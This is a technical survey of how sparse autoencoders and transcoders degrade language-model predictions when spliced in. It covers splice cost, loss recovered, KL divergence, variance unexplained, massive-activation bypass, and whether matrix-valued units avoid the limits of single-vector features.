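# The performance cost of sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and whether layer-level decompositions avoid it

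## Background: MLP layers, sparse features and the two kinds of sparse unit

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network computes in terms of its internal parts. The obvious parts of a large language model are its individual neurons, but these are mostly uninterpretable. Researchers therefore often use sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are separate networks fitted to an existing model. Each approximates one of the model's internal vectors as a combination of a few learned features chosen from many thousands. When researchers replace the original vector with this approximation, the model predicts text less well. Some researchers now argue that much of this loss comes from the form of the features rather than their small number, and they have built decompositions from larger pieces.

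### The layer under study

A transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). This vector is the token's residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the passage through one layer as two additions. The attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, adds something it computes from the current token's vector alone:

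x_mid = x_pre + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

(In the Pythia models, used in many of the experiments, both parts take x_pre as input and run in parallel.) Every part only adds to the stream, so a researcher can replace one MLP and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

The MLP itself has two steps. With bias terms left out, its output y for an input x is

y = D∗ᵀ φ(E∗ᵀx)

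The matrix E∗ turns x into a longer list of numbers, the nonlinear function φ acts on each of these numbers separately, and the matrix D∗ maps the result back to the width of the stream. The numbers in the middle, z∗ = φ(E∗ᵀx), are the neurons. In the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, x and y have 768 entries and there are 3,072 neurons. Many recent models use a gated version, which computes z∗ by multiplying two lists entry by entry, each computed from x, and then applies D∗ as before.

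That second step is worth writing out. If d∗₁, d∗₂ and so on are the rows of D∗, then

y = z∗₁d∗₁ + z∗₂d∗₂ + … 

so every neuron contributes a multiple of one fixed vector. An ordinary MLP is already a sum of vectors. It is hard to read because the sum has thousands of terms, most of them nonzero on any given token, and because the individual terms rarely mean one thing.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

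A single neuron may fire on city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names (an example from *From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The best-known explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They treat a feature as a property of the input that the network represents by a direction in the space of its activations. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, but the features then interfere, so that reading one also picks up a little of the others. If most features are absent most of the time, they seldom interfere, and a nonlinear function can filter out the small errors that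 remain. In one of the paper's experiments, a toy network had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were always present, it stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a smaller example, with three features in a plane at 120° to one another. If only one feature is present, with strength t, a readout along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes the two false readings and recovers the feature exactly. If all three are present with equal strength, their vectors cancel, and the readout is the same as when no features are present.

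If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic. But neurons can also be polysemantic when there are enough of them for every feature. For example, if two features lie along two neurons' axes, rotating both features by 45° makes each neuron respond to both, and rotating them back separates them perfectly. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from other causes such as this one. Superposition remains a productive working hypothesis for real models.

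*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) provides some of the better evidence that polysemantic neurons result from compression. The researchers trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer and only eight allowed to fire on each token. These neurons were fairly easy to interpret. They then trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the layers. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's association with the sparse layer. Dense neuron 310 combined four unrelated functions: body-part words after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". This shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons in a network that handles natural language. It is weaker evidence that GPT-2's neurons arose in the same way, because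 the researchers imposed the compression themselves.

### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and skip transcoders

If a dense layer is a compressed version of a wider, sparser one, a natural approach is to learn the wider one. Let H be the number of features in the new network, much larger than the number of neurons in the original. Let E and D be the new network's encoder and decoder matrices, z its list of feature activations, and σ a function that leaves only a few entries of z nonzero. For an MLP layer with input x and output y, the three standard designs, again without biases, are as follows.

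| Network | Takes in | Target | Feature activations | Approximation of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | y | y | z = σ(Eᵀy) | Dᵀz |
| Transcoder | x | y | z = σ(Eᵀx) | Dᵀz |
| Skip transcoder | x | y | z = σ(Eᵀx) | Dᵀz + Sᵀx |

In all three, Dᵀz is a weighted sum, z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, over the few active features. Each feature's encoder vector determines how strongly it activates, and the feature adds its decoder vector d, scaled by its activation z, to the output.

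SAEs can be trained on activations from parts of a model other than its MLPs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains them on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of the Qwen3 models. An SAE reconstructs its input vector from a sparse code, so it describes what is present at one point in the model but not how the model computed it.

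The transcoder addresses that gap, because it has to turn the layer's input into the layer's output. For Dunefsky and colleagues the main attraction was in tracing circuits, the chains of features behind a particular behaviour. Suppose feature i sits in an early transcoder and feature j in a later one, and let e_j be the encoder vector of j. The direct contribution of i to j is

z_i × (d_i · e_j)

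The first factor varies with the text, but the second depends only on the weights and is the same for every text. With SAEs on either side of an untouched MLP there is no such constant, because the connection runs through thousands of neurons whose response depends on the input. A researcher might then find that a feature for Polish surnames excites a later feature on one sentence, but be unable to say whether it does so in general. The formula leaves out routes through attention, and it describes the model only as far as the transcoder is a good copy of the MLP. It relies on the single fixed vector d_i, so any decomposition without such a vector loses this simple way of reading connections from the weights.

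In Korznikov and colleagues' story model, each MLP output is a sum of eight vectors from a known list, so they could check how well an SAE and a transcoder recovered the true vectors. The transcoder was more accurate, even though the SAE is given the MLP output it has to reconstruct. The transcoder's decoder vectors matched the true ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.709 (1 would be a perfect match), against 0.465 for the SAE's, and its reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower. The layer had the form that a transcoder assumes, which helps, but the transcoder kept its lead when the experimenters changed its number of active features or its selection rule. The MLPs of ordinary language models are dense and aren't guaranteed to have this form.

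*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a full matrix S that carries the input straight to the output. Part of what an MLP does is roughly linear, and S is meant to handle this part so that the features don't have to. The result is something of a hybrid of sparse features and a dense linear map. Training starts with D and S at zero and the output equal to the layer's average output. S is active on every token, so it does not count towards the sparsity, and the paper leaves the interpretation of S to later work.

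### L1 penalties and TopK selection

A wide network trained only to reproduce y would use as many features as possible. Two common methods prevent this.

The older one adds a penalty on the sum of the activations, known as the L1 norm. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders to minimise

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_H|)

where ŷ is the approximation and λ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. The number of active features then varies from token to token, and researchers report its average, L0. The trouble is that the penalty falls on the size of an activation as well as on its existence. Take a single feature with a decoder vector of length 1 and a true strength of a. The best value of z minimises (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2 whenever that is positive. With a = 4 and λ = 1 the network reports 3.5. It has found the right feature and still gets the output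 wrong, an effect called shrinkage.

Instead of using an L1 penalty, TopK selection keeps the K largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so training optimizes reconstruction alone. Paulo and colleagues used K values of 32, 64 and 128, with dictionaries of 32,768 or more features. K sets the sparsity directly, and no penalty shrinks the remaining activations towards zero, but a simple token gets as many features as a complicated one. TopK and L1 results are not strictly comparable at the same nominal sparsity, and part of any loss under L1 comes from shrinkage rather than from the small number of features.

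### Vectors or matrices as the unit

These designs all switch the same kind of unit on and off. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) calls this neuron-level sparsity and recommends layer-level sparsity instead, though the names are easy to misread.

Neuron-level sparsity means that each sparse unit behaves like a neuron, in that it has one activation and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output. An SAE or transcoder takes a whole vector as input (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2) rather than a single neuron's activation, and its features spread across many of the original neurons.

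In layer-level sparsity, each unit is a linear map, a matrix that takes in a vector and returns another. The term does not mean that the model has one unit per layer, or that whole layers switch off. Oldfield and colleagues' Mixture of Decoders (MxD) uses 21,490 such maps, called experts, to replace a single GPT-2 MLP, while a transcoder with the same number of parameters has 24,576 features. Another design, the sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT), also uses linear maps but restricts their rank.

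A small example makes the difference concrete. Let the output have three entries, and let two features be active, with decoder vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and activations 2 and 3. The output is

2 × (1, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 3, 5)

A single active matrix can produce the same output, (2, 3, 5), from a dense vector. If the matrix has rows (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1) and the vector is (1, 2, 1), the entries of the output are 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and 4 + 1 = 5.

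Suppose the input changes slightly, so that the dense vector becomes (2, 1, 1) while the same units stay active. The matrix now gives (3, 3, 3). The two features cannot produce this output, because the third entry of their weighted sum always equals the sum of the first two. The closest they can get is (2, 2, 4), which leaves a squared error of one ninth of the squared length of (3, 3, 3). Reducing this error requires another feature. A sparse autoencoder or transcoder has thousands of features, but it can use only K at a time.

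Counting active units can also make the matrix in the example look simpler than it is. The matrix counts as one active unit and the features as two, but the matrix contains nine numbers to the features' six, and it acts on a dense vector that still needs explaining. A decomposition with a single expert, always on and equal to the original D∗, would reproduce the MLP perfectly without explaining anything about it. A layer-level method therefore needs both a low loss and many specialised experts whose individual functions a person can understand.

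Oldfield and colleagues think neuron-level sparsity is "too restrictive" and that this causes the loss of performance. Alternatively, a dense layer may use most of its parts on most tokens, in which case any approximation that uses only a few parts will lose something, whatever the parts are made of. The story model of Korznikov and colleagues complicates both views. With eight of its 8,192 neurons active per token in each layer, it predicts text as well as a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer. This suggests, for a very small model, that a few single-vector units can be enough when the model is trained with them from the start. SAEs and transcoders instead have to imitate a layer that was trained without such a limit, and their loss of performance could come from sparsity itself or from the kind of unit chosen.

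## How the performance cost is measured, and how large it is

Researchers measure the cost by putting the sparse approximation into the model and checking how much worse the model predicts text. They can score the result in several ways, and the same approximation can look almost perfect or rather poor depending on which they use.

### The splicing procedure

The test needs a language model, a trained SAE or transcoder, and text that the sparse network was not trained on. It has four steps.

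1. Run the unmodified model on the text. At each position, record the probability p(t) that the model gives to the token t that actually comes next. The average of −log p(t) is the model's cross-entropy, L_orig.
2. Run the model on the same text again, as far as the place under study.
3. Compute the sparse approximation.
4. Overwrite the activation, or the MLP's output, with this approximation and run the remaining layers as usual. The same tokens now have probabilities q(t), and the average of −log q(t) is L_splice.

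The splice cost is the difference:

Δ = L_splice − L_orig

The splice cost is measured in nats per token when the loss uses natural logarithms. He and colleagues call it "delta LM loss", and Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) call it cross-entropy degradation in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*. It is easier to picture as a change in perplexity, which is e raised to the cross-entropy, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing. A splice cost of Δ multiplies the perplexity by e^Δ, so a cost of 0.1 nats raises it by about 10.5%.

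Nobody retrains the later layers for this test. They receive slightly unfamiliar inputs, and Δ includes whatever effect this has on them.

An SAE spliced into the residual stream has to reproduce everything the model passes forward for a token at that depth, whereas a transcoder replaces only what one MLP adds. An increase in loss of 0.1 nats is therefore not an equally good result for both, even in the same model.

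Δ is also an average over tokens, so it can hide large losses on a few of them. A rise of 0.08 nats on each of 1,000 tokens gives the same Δ as a rise of 8 nats on ten of them and no change on the rest. A rise of 8 nats makes a token about 3,000 times less probable, whereas a rise of 0.08 nats makes the prediction only slightly worse.

For the same reason, the splice cost does not determine the spliced model's score on a task benchmark. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, the usual score depends only on which of four answers the model rates highest. A small loss spread evenly across tokens might change no answers, while a loss concentrated on the tokens that decide the answer could change many. Measuring the effect on MMLU therefore requires running MMLU on the spliced model.

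### Loss recovered

Many studies divide the splice cost by the damage from removing the activation altogether. This requires a third run, in which the experimenter sets the activation to zero (or sometimes to its average) and records the cross-entropy L_del. Then

loss recovered = (L_del − L_splice) / (L_del − L_orig) = 1 − Δ / (L_del − L_orig)

A value of 1 means that the approximation performs as well as the original, and 0 means that it performs no better than deletion. Deletion usually damages performance severely, particularly in the residual stream, which makes the denominator so large that almost any approximation gets a high score.

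Measurements by Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how much this matters. Their GPT-2 has a cross-entropy of 3.958 nats and a splice cost of 0.081, so splicing raises its perplexity from about 52.3 to 56.7, or by 8%. Pythia-6.9B has a cross-entropy of 2.967 and a splice cost of 0.238, so its perplexity rises from about 19.4 to 24.7, or by 27%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that deletion brings both models to 10 nats. The loss recovered is

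GPT-2: 1 − 0.081 / (10 − 3.958) = 98.7%

Pythia-6.9B: 1 − 0.238 / (10 − 2.967) = 96.6%

Both figures sound excellent, and they are only two percentage points apart, although one splice is about three times as costly as the other.

Deleting a single MLP may raise the loss far less, because the rest of the residual stream remains. If deletion raised the loss by only 0.5 nats, a splice that raised it by 0.08 nats would give a loss recovered of 84%. So a residual-stream SAE can score higher than a transcoder that raises the loss by the same amount. The measure is most useful for comparing approximations of the same activation in the same model, where the denominator stays fixed.

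Small differences in loss recovered can matter even near 1. For one group of SAEs in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), increasing the training text from 5 million to 500 million tokens raised loss recovered only from 0.995 to 0.997. The unrecovered share fell from 0.5% to 0.3%, so the loss added by splicing in the SAEs fell by about two fifths, subject to rounding. These SAEs had between 1,700 and 2,000 features active on an average token, which is very loose sparsity. A high loss recovered is therefore hard to judge without also knowing L0.

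SAEBench, a benchmark suite that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, has core metrics for reconstruction, sparsity and the effect on the model's predictions, which it measures with loss recovered. Its other tests evaluate the features themselves, such as whether one feature is enough to detect a concept. As Delisle and Tan note, the SAEBench study found that a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity did not reliably improve scores on these other tests.

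### KL divergence

Splice cost looks only at the token that actually comes next. KL divergence compares the whole distribution of the original model, p, with that of the spliced model, q:

KL = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and researchers then average it over positions. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) defines the measure this way, with the SAE's reconstructions injected into the model's forward pass.

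KL divergence can detect changes in a model's predictions that cross-entropy can miss. Suppose the original model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, both models have the same cross-entropy at this position, so the measured performance cost is zero. But the spliced model is a quarter as likely to write the second token and four times as likely to write the third. The KL divergence includes these changes and is 0.4 × log 4 − 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.42 nats.

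If the text followed the model's own probabilities exactly, the average splice cost would equal the KL divergence. Real text doesn't follow them exactly, and the splice cost on a single token can be negative, so chance improvements on some tokens offset damage on others. KL divergence is never negative, but it counts every change as harm, including one that makes the right token more likely. It is also insensitive to rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the divergence is only about 0.001 nats.

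KL divergence seems the better measure of how closely the spliced model behaves like the original, and splice cost seems better for measuring how good a language model it remains. However, some sparse networks are trained directly on KL divergence, so a low value is partly a result of that training. McDougall and colleagues train a few of their networks this way in a final stage.

### Normalised error

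The cheapest measure does not involve the model's predictions at all. The fraction of variance unexplained, in the form that Delisle and Tan use, is

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where E is an average over tokens, x̂ is the reconstruction and x̄ is the average activation. For a transcoder, the MLP output y takes the place of x. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always answering with the average. Some studies report 1 − FVU as variance explained, and some divide by E‖x‖² instead and call the result normalised mean squared error.

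FVU weights errors of the same size equally in every direction, but the later layers may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. For example, He and colleagues compared SAEs with 80 and 160 active features on Qwen3-1.7B. On average over the layers, using 160 features barely changed the variance explained but generally lowered the splice cost.

A worse problem comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the residual stream, mostly on a few tokens. Early MLP layers write them, and they help to make certain tokens into attention sinks, which attract attention from the heads in later layers. As a result, a single direction can account for nearly all the variance. This direction is the first principal component, or PC1. If w is PC1's share of the variance, the error splits as

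FVU_total = w × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w) × FVU_content

where "content" means everything outside PC1. In the middle of Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found w = 0.99888. Their SAE reconstructed PC1 almost exactly and left 33% of the content variance unexplained, which gives

FVU_total ≈ 0.00112 × 0.33 ≈ 0.00037

So the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance but misses a third of nearly all the variation that distinguishes ordinary tokens from one another. The 0.04% of variance left unexplained understates the content error by a factor of about 890.

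Delisle and Tan's SAEs still explain much more of the content variance than an ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) that also uses the 64 best coefficients for each token. PCA left 47% of the variance unexplained on Qwen-2.5-7B. On GPT-2 it left 36%, while the SAE left 14%. The SAEs' remaining error is still large.

### Splice costs in nine models

Delisle and Tan provide the most convenient recent measurements because they used the same recipe for every model. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on the residual stream at the output of the middle block, using 5 million token activations from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each SAE had four times as many features as the stream has dimensions, for example 3,072 for GPT-2. The costs below come from one training run per model and 256 validation sequences, which contain about 18,000 predictions. Blocks are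 numbered from zero, and the rise in perplexity is calculated from the standard cost.

| Model | Block | Cross-entropy before (nats) | Splice cost (nats) | Rise in perplexity | Splice cost with bypass (nats) | Reduction through bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 of 12 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 8.4% | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 3 of 6 | 4.540 | 0.176 | 19.2% | 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 6 of 12 | 3.953 | 0.159 | 17.3% | 0.147 | 7.8% |
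| Pythia-1.4B | 12 of 24 | 3.190 | 0.108 | 11.4% | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16 of 32 | 2.967 | 0.238 | 26.9% | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 2.725 | 0.089 | 9.3% | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14 of 28 | 2.510 | 0.115 | 12.2% | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 26 | 3.107 | 0.089 | 9.3% | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 of 42 | 2.884 | 0.080 | 8.4% | 0.078 | 2.8% |

Inserting the standard SAE at one point in the middle of the model raises perplexity by 8% to 27%. The increase has no simple relation to model size. Within the Pythia family, the increase in loss falls from 0.176 nats at 70 million parameters to 0.108 at 1.4 billion, then more than doubles at 6.9 billion. These results cover only one layer and one training run per model, which is too little evidence to base a theory on.

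The normalised errors from the same study predict these costs poorly. Gemma-2-9B has a total FVU of 0.067, about 180 times that of Qwen-2.5-7B, but a lower splice cost. Removing PC1 from the calculation puts this pair in the right order but does not solve the problem in general. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have streams of the same width, SAEs of the same size, almost the same cross-entropy and similar content errors (0.141 and 0.149), but Pythia-160M's splice cost is twice GPT-2's.

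These SAEs are small and were trained on little data, so they probably reduce performance more than a well-funded project's SAEs would. In a separate experiment on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that doubling the number of features lowered content FVU from 0.149 to 0.131. Doubling the number of *active* features, to 128, lowered it to 0.113. The table is best read as a guide to the usual scale of the performance loss.

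### The bypass treatment

The last two columns concern the correction that Delisle and Tan propose for massive activations. They first compute the PC1 direction v from the training activations. For each activation, after subtracting the average, they remove the component along v:

x′ = x − (vᵀx)v

The researchers train the SAE on x′ alone. When they splice it into the model, they add (vᵀx)v and the average back to the SAE's output. The model therefore still receives its massive activations, which its attention sinks depend on, but the sparse features no longer have to produce them.

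This cut the splice cost by 43.8% on Qwen-2.5-7B and by only 2.8% on Gemma-2-9B. The other seven reductions lie between 0.6% and 10.6%.

The number of features that point partly along PC1 probably explains much of the difference. Delisle and Tan counted the active features with a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with PC1. On tokens with massive activations, which were 1% to 3% of the text, about 63 of the 64 active features met this threshold in all three models tested. On the remaining tokens, about 3 did in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B, but 27 did in Qwen-2.5-7B. The Qwen SAE was therefore using a large part of its nominal budget of 64 features, on almost every token, for features partly aligned with one direction. In the Gemma models, PC1 accounts for a much smaller share of the variance, about 70% in Gemma-2-9B, so there was less to gain.

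Bypass uses 65 coefficients where the standard SAE uses 64, because it adds the PC1 coefficient vᵀx. To check whether this explains the improvement, Delisle and Tan trained versions with 63 sparse features plus the PC1 coefficient, for a total of 64. These kept 99.4% of the improvement in content reconstruction on Qwen-2.5-7B and between 68% and 80% on three other models, so the extra coefficient accounts for almost none of the gain on Qwen and some of it on the other three.

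The bypass resembles the skip connection of a skip transcoder, but it uses one direction instead of a full matrix. It barely changes the performance loss for most of the nine models, so massive activations are a serious problem for measuring SAEs but cannot be the main reason splicing reduces performance. The other causes concern what a few fixed vectors can represent.

### Large released suites

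Training good SAEs is expensive, and many researchers rely on collections released by large laboratories. Google DeepMind (2025) released one of the largest, Gemma Scope 2, on 19 December 2025. McDougall and colleagues report that it covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, as well as transcoders, both with and without skip connections. The dictionaries have from about 16,000 to a million features, and their target L0 ranges from 10 to 150.

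The performance cost of splicing in a reconstruction depends on the layer, the place within the layer, the dictionary and the sparsity. In the Qwen3 suite of He and colleagues, for example, splicing a reconstruction of the attention output into Qwen3-1.7B tended to reduce performance more than splicing in one of the MLP output or the residual stream. For the MLP output and the residual stream, the cost was low in the first two layers, rose markedly in layers 2 to 4 (counting from zero), and gradually fell again towards the end of the model. For attention outputs at the same L0, the cost was less stable from layer to layer with SAEs of 65,000 features than with SAEs of 16,000.

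He et al. suggest that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage where features are more heavily mixed. This is a guess, but the same pattern appears at two different places in the model, which gives it some support. Because results vary by layer, a figure from one conveniently chosen layer may be a poor guide to the rest of the suite.

Normalised errors are even harder to compare across suites, because developers normalise and filter activations differently. Delisle and Tan measured the ratio of content FVU to total FVU in several released collections:

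| Released suite | Median content FVU divided by total FVU |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02 to 1.05 |
| Pythia | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |

At the median ratio, a Gemma Scope 2 SAE with a total FVU of 10% would leave 21% of the content unexplained. The extreme value for Qwen Scope is mostly due to which tokens are included. Its developers removed activations with extreme norms before training, and when Delisle and Tan removed about 0.8% of the activations at the layers they tested, the ratio fell to about 1.03. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the ratio is 10.9 in the original activation space and 1.03 after the normalisation that these SAEs apply to each token. The reported error for the same SAE could therefore differ considerably depending on the choice of tokens and normalisation.

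### Lost pretraining compute

An older measure uses neither deletion nor variance. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., OpenAI, 2024) estimates how much compute it would take to train an ordinary language model that predicts text as well as the model with the SAE spliced in. For GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE, this was about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The conversion uses a scaling curve, which relates the loss of a family of models to their training compute C. Suppose the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), an exponent chosen only for illustration, and the full model has a loss of 2 nats. With a tenth of the compute, the loss would be 2 × 10^0.05, or about 2.24 nats, so a splice that raised the loss by 0.24 nats would correspond to losing 90% of the compute. An increase of 0.1 nats would already correspond to losing about 62%, because returns to compute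 diminish so steeply.

This makes the measure a useful corrective to loss recovered, which can be about 99% for the same 0.1 nats. However, the result depends on the scaling curve, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models, and the same increase in loss looks worse on a flatter curve. The spliced GPT-4 also need not resemble a model trained with a tenth of the compute in anything except average loss. It may retain most of the knowledge and skills that a smaller model may lack, and instead make errors scattered over its predictions.

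### Replacing every MLP layer at once

All of these figures are for a single splice in an otherwise intact model. Explaining a whole computation requires replacing many layers, and the errors then interact. The first approximation changes the residual stream, so the second sparse network receives an input the original model would not have produced. It may activate the wrong features, and its output will contain its own error plus the effects of the earlier one.

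Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tried this at Anthropic with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature in such a network reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The approximation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ z_1 + D_2→ℓ z_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ z_ℓ

where z_j holds the feature activations at layer j and D_j→ℓ holds the vectors that these features write to layer ℓ. They trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They then replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, left attention running normally, and checked whether the most likely next token was still the same.

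With the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the fully replaced model chose the same token as the original model in 50% of cases. The test was fairly demanding because Ameisen and colleagues excluded trivial continuations by keeping only prompts on which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would presumably be higher on unselected text, but the harder predictions are the ones a researcher would most want to explain.

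Small errors at each layer could produce such a result. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs. If each replacement preserved the top token 96% of the time, and the failures were independent, all 17 together would preserve it about 50% of the time (0.96^17). This is only a rough illustration, because the failures are certainly not independent and a cross-layer transcoder doesn't treat its layers separately. But it shows why a small cost for one layer is weak evidence that the cost for the whole model is small.

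The reconstruction errors behind this result were also substantial. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalised error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers, with 88 features active per token. The 30-million-feature transcoder for Haiku had an error of 21.7% with 235 active. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. The average fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was 27% with 360 active features per token. When each layer had ten active features, the FVU was between 5% and 12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. Letting the network distribute the 360 features freely across layers lowered the FVU in the middle layers by one to two percentage points.

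Making the transcoder bigger reduces its error slowly. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiments, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) fell by about 11% of its value with each doubling of the dictionary and by about 9% with each doubling of the number of active features. If these trends continued far beyond the fourfold ranges they tested, halving the error would take a dictionary about 76 times as large, or about 200 times as many active features.

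For circuit analysis, Ameisen and colleagues add the remaining error back. For each prompt, they compute the difference between the true and approximate output of every MLP and insert it as an "error node". The output then matches the original model's exactly, but the error nodes are unexplained. Two scores measure how much of the computation avoids them. The completeness score is the average share of each node's inputs that comes from features or tokens, with more weight on nodes that affect the output more. The stricter replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through any error node.

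On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer had a completeness score of 0.78 but a replacement score of only 0.37, because their chains of features are longer and a chain with any error in it doesn't count toward the replacement score. Over 100 prompts, the best transcoder of Zhuo and colleagues scored 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement, so around two fifths of the influence passed through at least one unexplained node.

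These scores also depend on more than accuracy. In the same comparison, a less accurate transcoder, with an FVU of 32%, had a better replacement score than one with an FVU of 28% (0.589 against 0.577). The less accurate transcoder had 452 active features, compared with 360 for the other, and Zhuo and colleagues attribute its higher score to the additional paths. Even with the error added back, the replacement can respond differently from the original when perturbed. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the corrected model and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

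The averages can also be far too optimistic for unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with erratic spelling and capitalisation, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the origin of the refusal through them.

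## Why units that write a single vector lose information

Researchers have blamed the loss on units that write only a single vector, on dictionaries that are too small, and on flaws in training. Only the first is a reason to replace vectors with matrices. If a transcoder had perfect training and as many features as it needed, but still only K active on each token, any remaining error would come from the unit. If the error disappeared only when the dictionary became impractically large, that would also count against the unit, but less strongly, because the objection would then be to the resources required.

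### The subspace argument

With K active features, a transcoder's output is a weighted sum of K decoder vectors. Apart from a constant bias, it therefore lies in a subspace of at most K dimensions. For GPT-2 with K = 32, that is 32 of 768 dimensions. Oldfield and colleagues contrast this with a layer whose active units are matrices, each of which can produce outputs that span all 768. They call the restriction only "potentially limiting", and they note that Paulo and colleagues had made a similar speculation.

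Their caution is justified, because every vector lies in a one-dimensional subspace, the line through it, so knowing that a single output lies in a small subspace tells us little. Restricting all outputs to the same 32 dimensions would do severe damage, but a transcoder's active features can change with every token, and there are about 10^105 ways to select 32 of its 24,576 features.

A rough calculation shows how much this choice helps. Suppose the outputs are random noise in 768 dimensions, which is the hardest case. A fixed set of 32 vectors captures 32/768 of their squared length, or about 4%. A transcoder with 24,576 random decoder vectors captures about a third if it uses the 32 that align best with each output. A real transcoder should do much better, because MLP outputs are far more regular than noise and training fits the decoder vectors to them. With unlimited features, the error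 would vanish even at K = 1, because the dictionary could hold a vector close to every output. The subspace argument therefore applies only to a dictionary of limited size.

Oldfield and colleagues also replaced MLPs with mixtures of low-rank linear experts at three different ranks, keeping 32 experts active and the number of parameters fixed. The model's loss rose as the rank fell, although even the low-rank mixtures did far better than transcoders. This experiment tests the subspace argument only indirectly, because the experts in these mixtures all build their outputs from one shared set of R vectors, where R is the rank. Lowering R therefore confines every token to the same R-dimensional subspace, whereas a transcoder's subspace can change from token to token. The experiment shows that a fixed bottleneck raises the loss, but not how much a changing one would.

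### The limit on the response to small changes

A stricter limit applies to how the output changes with the input. Let A be the set of active features. As long as A stays the same, the transcoder's Jacobian is

J = Σ d_i e_iᵀ, summed over the features i in A

Each term is a matrix of rank one, so J has rank at most K. A larger dictionary doesn't help, because the bound holds for any K features. In GPT-2 with K = 32, there are at least 736 independent directions in which a small change to the input leaves the transcoder's output exactly as it was. The original MLP has the Jacobian

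J∗ = D∗ᵀ diag(φ′(E∗ᵀx)) E∗ᵀ

GPT-2's nonlinear function has a nonzero slope almost everywhere, so nearly all 3,072 neurons contribute to J∗, and its rank can reach 768.

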